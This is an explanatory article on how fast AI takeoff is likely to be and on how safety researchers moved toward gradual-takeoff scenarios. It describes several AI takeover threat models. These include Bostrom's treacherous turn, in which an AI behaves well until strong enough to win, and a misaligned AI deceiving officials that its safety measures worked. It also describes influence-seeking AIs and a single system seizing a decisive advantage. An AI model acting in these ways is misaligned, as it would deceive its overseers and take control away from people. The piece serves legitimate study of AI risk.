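# Fast and gradual AI takeoff, and why safety researchers came to treat the gradual case as the main one

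## What do "fast" and "gradual" AI takeoff mean?

An AI takeoff is the transition from AI with roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. People who study the risks of advanced AI have long disagreed about how quickly this transition would happen and what the world would look like during it. In a fast takeoff, the most powerful AI arrives before weaker AI has had time to transform the world. In a gradual takeoff, weaker AI has large effects, for example on the economy, before AI far beyond human ability appears.

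The usual starting point of a takeoff is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most cognitive work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, defines AGI similarly, as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level in a wide range of domains. The end point is superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best people in nearly every field.

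A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a given level. Takeoff speed is separate, so two forecasters can agree that AGI will come in 2035 while one expects superintelligence a week later and the other expects it in 2060. Both kinds of forecast depend heavily on which milestone is used. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, but the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116, even though the two milestones sound nearly alike.

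Much of the argument about speed concerns recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems helps to build the next. Self-improvement can be partial. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* starts with a coding assistant that does perhaps 1% of the work of creating a new AI. Later systems might do 5% or 50%, and an AGI, by definition, could do all of it. If the feedback becomes strong enough to accelerate AI progress sharply, the result is an intelligence explosion.

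### Takeoff by the clock

The best-known definition is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which classifies takeoffs by the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Katja Grace's reading-group summary, *Superintelligence 6*, lists the landmarks along the way. The first after human level is "crossover", when the system itself supplies most of the effort to improve it. Then a single system matches the whole of human civilisation, and later it reaches what Bostrom called strong superintelligence.

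Clock time matters because institutions need time to respond. *Redefining Fast Takeoff* gives Bostrom's argument that a slow takeoff should be reasonably safe, since humanity would have time to coordinate and to work out how to make AI pursue the goals its makers intend. A government can pass a law, find that it was a bad one and replace it over decades, but over a weekend it has only what it prepared beforehand.

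The two ends of the interval are hard to define. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, notes that the criteria for whether a takeoff has occurred are generally ambiguous. Matthew Barnett's *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, the fullest comparison of the rival definitions, collects several attempts to fix this. The researcher Tobias Baumann expected AI to pass people in some domains long before others, so no single moment would count as reaching "human level". He preferred to track how quickly autonomous AI systems' share of world economic activity rises. Besides physical time, he allowed for "economic time", which adjusts for the rate of growth, and "political time", which adjusts for the rate of social change. Other critics would count the work needed to make the systems safe, which is closer to what they care about but much harder to measure.

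Tom Davidson's model for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy defines takeoff as the period between AI that could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could perform all of them. Davidson concedes that the 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary. But 5% might reflect one isolated success, such as automated driving, and by 50% AI might already be transforming the world.

Estimates of how long takeoff will last can differ by years depending on what counts as its start. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, points out on the blog Planned Obsolescence that people who expect AGI within a year or two often have a mild version of it in mind. This definition makes their timelines shorter and their takeoffs longer without changing what they expect to happen.

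### Takeoff by world output

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), defined takeoff speed in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) by the growth of gross world product, the world's total economic output in a year. This definition doesn't depend on what counts as human-level intelligence. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Similarly, a slow takeoff has an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling. If the four-year doubling does not come first, the takeoff is fast.

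The four-year doubling must end before the one-year doubling begins. Otherwise nearly every path would qualify, because output at least doubles over any four years of growth that include a one-year doubling.

An economy that doubles in four years grows about 19% a year, since 1.19⁴ is roughly 2. At 3% a year, doubling takes about 23 years. To illustrate the definition, the table compares two imaginary world economies that both start with an output of 100 and double in size during their fifth year. One grows at 19% a year for the first four years, and the other at 3%. The table also includes a path on which AI output triples every year.

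| End of year | 19% growth, then a doubling | 3% growth, then a doubling | AI output tripling yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 119 | 103 | 106 |
| 2 | 141 | 106 | 117 |
| 3 | 168 | 109 | 145 |
| 4 | 200 | 113 | 222 |
| 5 | 400 | 225 | 447 |

In Christiano's sense, the economy that grew at 19% had a slow takeoff and the one that grew at 3% had a fast one. But the "slow" economy is larger in every year after the start and ends at nearly twice the size of the "fast" one. If the one-year doubling happens on the same date, a slow takeoff changes the economy more, and earlier, than a fast one does.

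Slow takeoff is also very quick by any ordinary standard. An economy growing 19% a year doubles in about four years, while one growing 3% a year takes about 23. According to Daniel Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Christiano has described slow takeoff as resembling the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Readers who see the word "slow" without the definition tend to imagine decades to adjust, or to conclude that AGI itself must be far away. The forum post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* proposes the terms "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", instead.

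The tripling path comes from a simple model in *A slow takeoff might still look fast*. In the model, AI can substitute perfectly for human workers, so total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The economy first doubles within one year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much. Four years before AI matches human output, it produces about one eightieth as much as people. The table adds 3% annual growth in human output, so the economy more than doubles over those four years, which makes the takeoff slow. But someone living through it would see annual growth of about 6%, 11%, 24%, 53% and then 100%. More than half of the four-year gain comes in the fourth year.

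In this model, takeoff is fast if AI output grows by more than roughly a factor of three per year, and slow if it grows by less. If AI output grew tenfold each year, the economy's one-year doubling would begin when AI was producing only about an eighth as much as people, and the economy would have grown by barely a quarter over the previous four years. That is a fast takeoff, even though AI output grew at a constant rate throughout.

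World output is also an imperfect measure of technology, because goods count for less in it as they get cheaper. Suppose AI lowers the cost of only half of what people buy, and people keep buying the two halves in fixed proportion. A tenfold fall in cost would multiply output by about 1.8, and a ten-thousandfold fall would multiply it by only about 2. Two very different levels of AI would therefore produce nearly the same growth figures.

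Finally, output might never double in a year. Barnett calls this "no takeoff", the belief that AI will not push world growth to a very high rate, perhaps above 30% a year. This belief is compatible with superintelligent computers existing. Cotra suspects that many people who are relaxed about AI risk hold a similar view, and expect something called AGI within a few years but expect it to change rather little.

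### Jumps and smooth curves

The tenfold case shows why "fast" and "discontinuous" need separate definitions. A discontinuity is a jump in capability far above the previous trend. AI Impacts measures its size in years of past progress, as *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* explains. If some measure of performance has been doubling every two years and a new system is four times better than the trend predicted, the discontinuity equals four years of progress. Barnett defines a continuous takeoff as one in which powerful AI develops roughly as one would expect from extrapolating past progress.

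Continuous progress can still be extremely fast. Suppose a capability takes two years to double, then one year, then six months, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before. Ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, would take just under four years, compared with twenty at a constant two-year doubling time. The curve would have no breaks. Some of Barnett's readers objected to the word "continuous" for this reason and preferred "gradual" or "incremental".

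Whether a change counts as a discontinuity depends on how much history one extrapolates from. Progress was much faster between 1800 and 1900 than between 1700 and 1800, so a careful forecaster who extended the eighteenth-century trend would have been badly wrong about the nineteenth century. People can therefore disagree about whether the Industrial Revolution was a discontinuity, and they will be able to disagree about AI for the same reason.

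### One project or many

The early debate was at least as much about whether capabilities would be concentrated in one system as about how fast they would grow. In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a long series of blog posts over whether AI would be able to improve its own capabilities very quickly, an event they nicknamed "foom". In Yudkowsky's scenario, a single system quickly becomes so capable that the rest of the world can no longer control it. Hanson expected capabilities to grow across many projects at once, with none getting far ahead of the rest.

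People often class Hanson's view as "slow takeoff", but Barnett warns against taking the label literally. Hanson has argued that machine intelligence could make the economy double on a timescale of months, which would be extraordinarily fast. His takeoff is "slow" only in the sense that no single actor pulls far ahead of the others. Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes on future technology, holds a partly similar view. He expects AI to take the form of many specialised services and regards self-improvement as a continuum, from the whole world working on a system to a system improving itself with almost no outside help.

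Concentration matters because of what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others. Katja Grace (2014) explains in *Superintelligence 7* that the leading project needs a big enough gap between its own capability and everyone else's, and that a faster takeoff widens this gap. In the historical cases Bostrom considered, leaders were a few months to a few years ahead of the next project. With a six-month lead, a project whose takeoff lasts a week would finish before its nearest rival begins, while in a thirty-year takeoff the rival would be only half a year behind. For takeoffs of intermediate length, the outcome depends on how capability grows over time, because if growth accelerates, a project that started only slightly later may still be far less capable when the leader reaches superintelligence.

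Even a fast takeoff might not give one project a decisive advantage, because ideas leak and governments can seize projects. In a guest note to Grace's post, Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. Grace adds that AI could become more capable than all of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, if different parties control different copies of it. Control of new technologies has usually been spread out in this way.

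### Losing control before growth rises

In his essay, written at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, Kokotajlo argues that the important event for safety is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, and that world output is the wrong thing to watch. He thinks this point will more likely than not come before annual growth reaches 9%, his threshold for a noticeable acceleration.

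Faster growth and a point of no return would both result from advances in AI, but they might require different abilities and arrive after different delays. To accelerate the whole world economy, firms have to design products, test them, build factories and displace established competitors. AI also has to become cheaper than the workers it replaces. Gaining political influence might require much less. A single system that costs a million dollars a day to run is too expensive to automate ordinary jobs, but it could steer a political faction. An AI with the wrong goals might not even need to do that if it could persuade officials that the method used to make it safe had worked and that the critics were paranoid. Rival superpowers might also hoard their best AI, so that technology that could have raised growth never goes on sale.

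Kokotajlo uses European conquest as a historical precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, but world output began to climb steeply only around 1850. The growth figures were disputed in the forum discussion of *Against GDP as a metric*, where Kokotajlo replied that he had picked 1700 as the moment when things first seemed to be "blowing up", and that the point of no return had already passed by then. A single analogy is weak evidence, and he cautions against relying on it.

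Barnett offered better support in a comment on the essay. Economists have found that a general-purpose technology such as the steam engine or the electric dynamo can lower output at first, while firms pay to reorganise around it. Kokotajlo reports that Christiano remained unconvinced. Christiano expects AI products to have far shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, so firms could deploy a system and raise growth in the months or years before a substantially better one exists. They disagree about how long deployment takes, which is an empirical question. The essay makes a stronger case that growth and loss of control could come years apart than that loss of control would come first.

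Kokotajlo would instead call a takeoff slower the more it meets five conditions in the run-up to the point of no return. The conditions are that smaller failures give warning, the important AI systems differ from one another, many people are worried about AI risk, progress is spread over many projects, and the world has already become strange and fast-moving. He admits that this definition has no precise threshold, but says he would rather refine a definition of the right thing than keep a precise definition of the wrong one.

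He then describes a scenario that is fast by his conditions but slow by Christiano's. A government joins with a leading company, requisitions the country's major computing centres and produces a human-level AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AGI is clever enough to neutralise its opponents, and the point of no return soon passes. But at that price it cannot transform the economy, and the limits placed on it take time to overcome, so world output takes four years to double after humans have lost control of the outcome.

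### Rapid progress inside the laboratory

The same split can occur without a struggle for power if AI improves quickly inside a few companies and spreads slowly outside them. Cotra illustrates this by measuring takeoff in physical technology such as batteries, materials and robots. The measure is how many years of progress, at the old human pace, each calendar year would bring if AI could do all the intellectual work of the scientists in these fields in 2028.

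On the fast view, AI that automates AI research sets off a feedback loop in software alone and becomes vastly superhuman within months. Physical technology barely changes during those months, then advances by centuries in months or less. On the slow view, the loop also needs machines to take over the physical side of AI production, so it runs more gradually, and the physical world changes visibly before AI can fully replace scientists. Even in Cotra's "slow" scenario, the world becomes unrecognisable within years of AI automating science.

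Suppose that one company goes from AGI to superintelligence in six months. Regulation, construction times and customers' habits then hold world growth to 19% a year for four years, before output doubles in a single year. This takeoff is moderate by Bostrom's definition and slow by Christiano's. Yet during those first six months, weaker AI had not transformed anything, and the economy was still growing at an ordinary 3%. A forecast of slow takeoff in Christiano's sense therefore leaves open how long such a company would have between its first AGI and a system far more capable than its staff.

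## Was fast takeoff really neglected?

Before about 2018, safety researchers wrote more about fast takeoff than about any other scenario, and gradual takeoff was the minority view. Most machine-learning researchers at the time wrote nothing about takeoff at any speed. The claim that fast takeoff was neglected fits safety research better between about 2018 and 2024, when much of the field turned to gradual scenarios, though fast takeoff still had some prominent defenders.

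A better-supported complaint is that people who wrote about fast takeoff seldom argued for the assumption it depended on most, that a human-level system would appear suddenly in a world that weaker AI had barely changed.

### From Good to Bostrom, 1965–2014

The idea of a fast takeoff is older than AI safety as a field. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that an "ultraintelligent" machine could design machines better than itself and so set off an "intelligence explosion". In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, took up the theme at a NASA symposium in an essay on the coming "technological singularity". Ben Garfinkel (2018), a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, reviewed this literature in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a talk to the effective altruism community. He counts Good among the writers who raised the danger only briefly,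 and names Yudkowsky's essays as the main source of arguments before 2014.

Those essays were about fast takeoff. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) quotes as representative a 2008 passage in which Yudkowsky wrote that self-improvement past a critical point reaches superintelligence within weeks or less. He debated Hanson the same year. Thousands of blog readers followed the debate, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, whose author was one of them. It has become a kind of founding event among transhumanists, who hope to extend human abilities through technology.

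So gradual takeoff had an able advocate in Hanson from early on. But he expected the first human-level AIs to be uploaded copies of human brains, and his version of the argument became less relevant as machine learning advanced much faster than brain uploading.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought the argument to readers well beyond blogs in 2014. The Economist reviewed the book and concluded that the arrival of a second intelligent species deserved hard thinking, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*.

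Five years later, Tom Adamczewski, who had also worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, found in *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019) that the book assumes superintelligence will probably emerge through a discontinuous jump, and that several main steps in its argument need this assumption. A single system can gain a decisive strategic advantage only if its rivals have nothing comparable. People can't solve the alignment problem by trial and error if there are no slightly weaker systems to learn from. The jump also supports Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns against people once it is strong enough to win. With gradual progress, some weaker AI would probably attempt the same deception earlier and fail publicly.

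It is hard to describe fast takeoff as a neglected topic in 2014, because the best-known book on AI risk was built around it. Without a sudden jump in AI capabilities, a catastrophe could still happen, but the book's reasons for calling a catastrophe likely would be much weaker.

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who still expects a sudden takeoff, remembers the period the same way. In his 2025 essay *Foom & Doom 1*, he writes that "a decade or two ago" people commonly discussed scenarios in which a small team's system goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or perhaps months, and then wipes out humanity. This is one participant's memory, but the period he describes, roughly 2005 to 2015, fits the publication dates.

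### Why machine-learning researchers stayed out of it

Most people building AI systems took no part in the debate. Garfinkel observed in 2018 that many AI researchers, perhaps most, found the argument implausible when they saw it summarised, and that hardly any sceptical expert had answered it point by point. *Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel's "How sure are we about this AI stuff?"*, a reply to his talk, gives Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, two leading figures in machine learning, as examples, and says they thought the arguments so obviously wrong that they saw no point in engaging further. The IEEE Spectrum article is harsher and accuses well-known researchers of "various forms of denial".

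Garfinkel was more sympathetic to them in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (2020), an interview by Lempel, Wiblin and Harris for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He thought the thought experiments were unrealistic, as even their inventors acknowledged. People could describe a pandemic or a changed climate in concrete terms, but not an AI catastrophe. The arguments also used abstract notions such as "goals" and "intelligence" that had little to do with how researchers were actually building AI. As he remembered it, Bostrom's chapter on giving AI systems goals had only about two paragraphs on reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards and was then the main way to build advanced systems that act on their own. Many researchers also started from the observation that engineers usually fix the safety problems of a new technology, because nobody profits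 from unsafe products such as a bridge that collapses.

Garfinkel thought these were fair reasons to be suspicious at first, but they don't identify a mistake in the argument. He was less forgiving of critics who published confident dismissals of the argument without having studied it.

Some researchers who didn't discuss AI risk were still unsure about it. Müller and Bostrom surveyed 550 people with some claim to expertise in AI between 2012 and 2014. Those in ordinary technical research put the chance of an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, at around 7%, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*. Researchers who found the subject silly may not have replied, which would push the figure up.

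This kind of neglect is reasonably well documented for 2014 to 2020. Most of the testimony comes from people who took the risk seriously, so it is better evidence that sceptics published few rebuttals than of what sceptics privately thought. The testimony also doesn't support the idea that researchers neglected fast takeoff in favour of gradual takeoff. Their objections applied to AI catastrophe in general, and they weren't writing about gradual scenarios either.

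### An assumption that few people defended in print

Safety researchers wrote a lot about fast takeoff but did not argue for it much. Garfinkel (2020), in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, separates two hypotheses that people often treat as one, though either could happen without the other. The first is a "sudden emergence", in which AGI appears abruptly, without important precursors. The second is an "explosive aftermath", in which the capabilities of AGI rise very sharply once it exists.

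In the interview, Garfinkel called the sudden version "brain in a box". In this scenario, AI systems remain narrow and change the world little for a long time. Then, over perhaps a day or a month, one system appears that is about as capable as a person at most mental tasks. Classic accounts of AI risk tended to begin at this point and ask whether the new system would quickly make itself far more intelligent. Garfinkel said that writers had discussed this second jump "pretty extensively" but had published very little on why the first jump, from narrow systems to one with roughly human abilities, would happen at all.

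For the published case, he listed only parts of the 2008 debate and a few paragraphs in white papers. He could recall nothing in *Superintelligence* that directly compared the "brain in a box" scenario with a smoother path in which AI surpasses people at one task after another. Some researchers found it persuasive that human intelligence had appeared abruptly by evolutionary standards, but he knew of nothing longer than about a page that applied this to AI. He had learned most of the arguments in conversation.

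The omission matters because a feedback loop can begin in very different circumstances. If progress is gradual, the first system that can do everything a person can may already be far better than people at most of it. It would also arrive in a world full of other powerful systems. An argument that AGI will improve itself quickly doesn't show that it will do so in a world like today's.

Safety researchers did some analysis of fast takeoff. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky collected the competing historical analogies, found that they supported different conclusions, and tried to reason about the process of self-improvement directly. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* quotes him as saying that he used historical observations to set lower bounds on the curve relating what goes into intelligence to what comes out. But his 2013 paper mainly concerned the explosive aftermath,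 which Garfinkel agreed people had discussed.

Even there, gaps remained for years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), published in August by the research organisation Forethought, says that recent models have neglected the time it takes to go around the feedback loop once. It also describes as neglected a class of growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. Doubling times show the difference. If a capability's first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the last, it doubles infinitely many times within four years. If the doublings instead take two years, one year, two thirds of a year, half a year and so on, growth still outpaces any exponential, but the capability remains finite at every date, and ten doublings take nearly six years. Two forecasters could both predict an "explosion" while having these different paths in mind.

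One reply to Garfinkel was that he gave unpublished arguments too little weight. He explained that he needed to see an argument in detail before giving it much weight. An argument can be sound even if its supporters haven't written it up, but other people can't check it, and by 2020 supporters of AI safety were using the general case to justify career changes and millions of dollars in spending.

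Little had been written about gradual scenarios either. Garfinkel found the newer arguments plausible, but said that many of them came down to "a couple of blog posts written in the past year", and that he wouldn't want the whole case for the field to rest on those. In 2018 he had estimated that probably fewer than a hundred people worked on technical AI safety or governance with the very long term in mind. With so few researchers, most possible topics had a thin literature, and although fast takeoff received a large share of the attention, there was very little attention in total.

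### The turn around 2018

The balance shifted over about eighteen months. Christiano's *Takeoff speeds*, published in February 2018, revived some of Hanson's arguments and added new ones. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reviewed the reasons for expecting AGI to arrive in a jump and found them "uncompelling, but not decisively so". In January 2019, Richard Ngo listed at least six distinct arguments for working on AI safety in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*. He had previously seen them as different sides of one idea, but at a conference that month he realised that a person could accept any one of them and reject all the others.

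Adamczewski described the change in May of that year. Christiano and Grace no longer assumed a discontinuity but still saw the alignment problem as the source of the danger. In their scenarios, misaligned AIs spread through the economy and human values gradually lose their influence over the future. Other writers worried about deliberate misuse, war between great powers, or competition that wears away what people value. Adamczewski noted that these newer arguments were generally less detailed than the ones they were replacing.

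A new set of arguments can become prominent without anyone changing their mind. One commenter on his summary pointed out that some people had surely thought in 2010 that the main danger from AI was its use by bad people. The AI safety community would have left such people out earlier, but by 2019 it counted them as members. Another commenter suspected that many people who worked on sudden takeoff had always thought it less than 50% likely and had prepared for it because the stakes were so high. They could stop writing about fast takeoff without changing their beliefs.

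The old and new arguments also overlapped. For example, the worry about an AI arms race is one of the newer arguments, but, as one commenter observed, it depends on people expecting a sudden gain in capability to reward whoever moves first.

Belief in fast takeoff didn't vanish. Christiano, the leading gradualist, still gave it a chance of about one in three. Garfinkel told Lempel and colleagues that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, continued to expect much more abrupt progress. Garfinkel himself put the chance of a really large jump below 10%, a number he called somewhat made up. In late 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano debated the question again at length in blog posts and chat logs. A one-in-three chance of something potentially catastrophic is a large risk to leave out of a research plan, so the case that fast takeoff was later neglected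 depends more on where researchers put their effort than on what they believed.

### What safety researchers thought in 2020

The best numerical evidence comes from a survey that Clarke, Carlier and Schuett ran in August 2020 and published in 2021. They wrote to 135 researchers, most of them at leading AI safety and governance organisations, and 75 replied. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among five scenarios and an "other" category. The last column of this table shows how each scenario relates to takeoff speed.

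| Scenario | What happens | Does it need a fast takeoff? |
|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | One hostile AI quickly becomes able to dominate the world | Yes |
| Influence-seeking | Training accidentally produces many AIs that seek influence, and they fail catastrophically once capable enough | No |
| Easy-to-measure goals | AIs pursue what people can measure rather than what people care about, and people lose influence over the future | No |
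| War | Developments in AI lead to or worsen a catastrophic war between humans | No |
| Misuse | People deliberately use AI to cause the catastrophe | No |

Respondents as a group didn't favor any of the five scenarios. The median probability for each was between 10% and 12.5%, and "other" received 20%. Individuals disagreed sharply, and every scenario received 70% or more from at least one respondent. For "Superintelligence", the middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 20%. Respondents weren't confident in their answers, giving a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 (random guessing) to 6 (complete certainty).

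*Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* calls "Superintelligence" the "classic" scenario that started the field, and concludes that researchers' concerns had since diversified a lot. The survey supports this, with 69% of respondents saying they had lowered their probability for the scenario since their first year of work on AI safety or governance. The shift therefore can't be due only to newcomers with other concerns.

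But respondents could lower this probability without rejecting fast takeoff. As Clarke, Carlier and Schuett warned, they may have come to think that some other catastrophe would happen first. The scenario also requires a single AI to take over alone, so someone who expected a fast takeoff involving many AIs would have had to put the probability elsewhere.

The answers also don't show how likely a fast takeoff is. Suppose a researcher gives fast takeoff a 20% chance and gradual takeoff an 80% chance, and expects catastrophe in half of the fast cases and a tenth of the gradual ones. The probability of a fast takeoff that ends in catastrophe is then 10%, and the probability of a gradual one that does is 8%. Fast takeoff accounts for more than half of the risk of catastrophe, even though the researcher thinks gradual takeoff is four times as likely.

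The survey contradicts the claim that fast takeoff was neglected. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett wrote that the "Superintelligence" scenario had received far more scrutiny than the others, almost all of which had become prominent only in the previous four years or so, and they wanted more work on those alternatives. So as late as 2021, most of the accumulated writing was still about fast takeoff, even though new work had been moving away from it for about three years.

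### The return of fast scenarios

Fast takeoff came back into wide discussion in June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published "Situational Awareness", a series of essays. He projected from trends in computing power and algorithms that AGI would arrive by about 2027. He then argued that automated AI researchers could fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less.

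In Garfinkel's terms, Aschenbrenner predicts an explosive aftermath without a sudden emergence. The largest companies build AGI with known methods after years of visible progress, and the pace jumps only after that. Much of the gradualists' case was against the brain-in-a-box scenario, so Aschenbrenner could accept their picture of the years before AGI and still predict a very fast takeoff afterwards. His essays therefore reopened a question that had received less attention since the 2018 shift towards gradual takeoff. In AI 2027, a detailed scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, AI systems also take over AI research at a leading company.

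Comparing AI 2027 with Byrnes's own forecast shows how far the idea of fast takeoff had changed. Byrnes writes that AI 2027 depicts millions of person-years of research and development between the first seemingly relevant systems and superintelligence. He expects a new kind of AI to cross that gap with perhaps 0 to 30 person-years, and to need about as much computing power as one gaming graphics card.

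Byrnes writes that the vast majority of safety researchers now regard the older scenario as somewhere between "extraordinarily unlikely" and "already falsified", and that some find it funny that anyone believed it. He guesses that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance treat today's language models as on a smooth path to superintelligence. These are his impressions, and he disagrees with the majority. Even if they are accurate, they show only that researchers no longer expect a small team to make a secret breakthrough. Someone who expects a smooth path can still think automated research will bring superintelligence within months of AGI.

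This also explains how Luuk could write in 2026 that the intelligence explosion had become "foundational to AI safety discourse". He was arguing against Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom, whom academic papers still treat as the standard authorities on takeoff. Byrnes was describing what his colleagues now say to one another. A newcomer to alignment research around 2022 might hardly have met fast takeoff as a serious possibility, even though someone who read only the papers could easily think it had never lost its prominence.

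### Private discussion and missing counts

Nobody in this dispute offers a systematic count of publications. A useful count would sample safety papers and forum posts from each year, record what each one assumed about takeoff, and compare the proportions over time. It would have to separate papers that build on fast takeoff from those that merely cite Bostrom, and include a category for work that assumes no particular speed, such as a method for making a model's outputs more reliable. Without such a count, "around 2018" is a judgement based on a few influential texts and on what participants remember.

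Much of the discussion also took place in private. Garfinkel said in 2018 that many arguments existed only in people's heads or in individual conversations. When Adamczewski's piece appeared, one commenter guessed that its readers had already debated it in shared documents, and so felt discouraged from replying in public. In the 2020 survey, the "other" category had the highest median, and most of the scenarios respondents described under it had no public write-up. Researchers may have spent a good deal of time on fast takeoff after 2018 while publishing little or nothing about it.

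Clarke, Carlier and Schuett ran their survey once, four years before "Situational Awareness". Unless someone repeats it, no one can tell how many of the 69% who had lowered their estimates have since raised them.

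## Why would AI take off suddenly?

Most arguments for a sudden takeoff concern what Garfinkel called the explosive aftermath, in which AI improves rapidly after reaching roughly human ability. A few also try to explain why human-level AI would appear abruptly.

### Good's argument and the premise it leaves open

The original argument comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better ones, and Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

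But the argument doesn't establish how much better each machine would be. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of intelligence and designs a successor that scores 110. If the next gain is 5 points, the one after that 2.5, and so on, every machine designs one better than itself and no machine ever reaches 120. An explosion needs gains that don't shrink like this. The philosopher David Chalmers called the missing premise the "proportionality thesis". It holds that, for some class of systems, any increase in intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) treats this thesis as the central question.

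Even steady gains could arrive slowly. Yudkowsky uses the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942, to illustrate the difference between the size of gains and their timing. Each neutron in the reactor led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. It rose that slowly because the reaction depended on a small share of neutrons that emerge late, from the breakdown of fission products. If the immediate neutrons had produced the same 1.0006 on their own, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. He says he isn't arguing by analogy, since uranium atoms aren't intelligent.

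For AI, the delay depends on the kind of improvement. A new chip factory takes years, but an AI might rewrite its own code or rent more computers within hours. Small, quick gains can outgrow a large, slow one because they compound. An investment that returns 0.1% an hour, with the returns reinvested, grows to over 6,000 times the original stake in a year, far more than one that returns a hundredfold after a year. Yudkowsky therefore expects a self-improving AI to look for software gains first. If those run out early, it has to wait for new chip factories.

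Yudkowsky also thinks Good set the starting point for an intelligence explosion much higher than necessary. Evolution produced human intelligence without being able to think, so a machine well short of "ultraintelligent" might be able to start the process. He guessed that the starting point lay somewhere between an improved compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run) and many sped-up copies of a mind equal to the mathematician John von Neumann's. A system that was excellent at AI research but poor at handling people would be enough. On this view, the explosion could begin before anyone had built AGI in the usual sense.

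### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* expresses the rate at which a system's intelligence improves as optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort put into improving the system, whether by people or by the system itself. Recalcitrance is the difficulty of making further gains.

The system's intelligence, I, starts at 1. The constant c sets the initial pace of growth. Here c is 0.1 per year, so intelligence initially grows at 10% a year in every case.

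If effort and difficulty both stay constant, then dI/dt = c, and intelligence grows in a straight line, I = 1 + ct. This is roughly what happens when a research team of fixed size works on a problem that gets neither easier nor harder.

If the system does the research itself, effort rises in proportion to I. Then dI/dt = cI, so I grows exponentially, as I = eᶜᵗ, and doubles about every seven years.

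If difficulty also falls as the system improves, in proportion to 1/I, then dI/dt = cI², because dividing by 1/I is the same as multiplying by I. The solution is I = 1/(1 − ct), which becomes infinite at t = 1/c, after ten years.

| Year | Constant effort | Effort rises with I | Effort rises and difficulty falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 7.5 | 1.75 | 2.1 | 4 |
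| 9 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 100 |

No real machine becomes infinitely intelligent. At some point before year ten, the system must run short of electricity, chips or possible improvements, and the equation will stop being true. But this kind of growth might still give little warning. In the table, the three systems score 1.5, 1.6 and 2 after five years, and an observer with rough measurements might not be able to tell which curve a system was on.

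AI doing AI research isn't enough for an explosion, because the result depends heavily on how difficulty is assumed to rise. If difficulty rises in proportion to I, it exactly cancels the extra effort and growth is linear again, even though the AI is doing all of its own research. If difficulty rises with the square of I, the system takes 15 years to double and another 60 to double again.

In an earlier essay, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom judged that getting from existing technology to human-level AI looked much harder than getting from there to superintelligence, so the last stage might take days. He also noted that once the first artificial mind exists, copying it costs almost nothing apart from the hardware. The first human-level AI researcher could quickly become thousands, which would sharply increase the effort going into improving AI.

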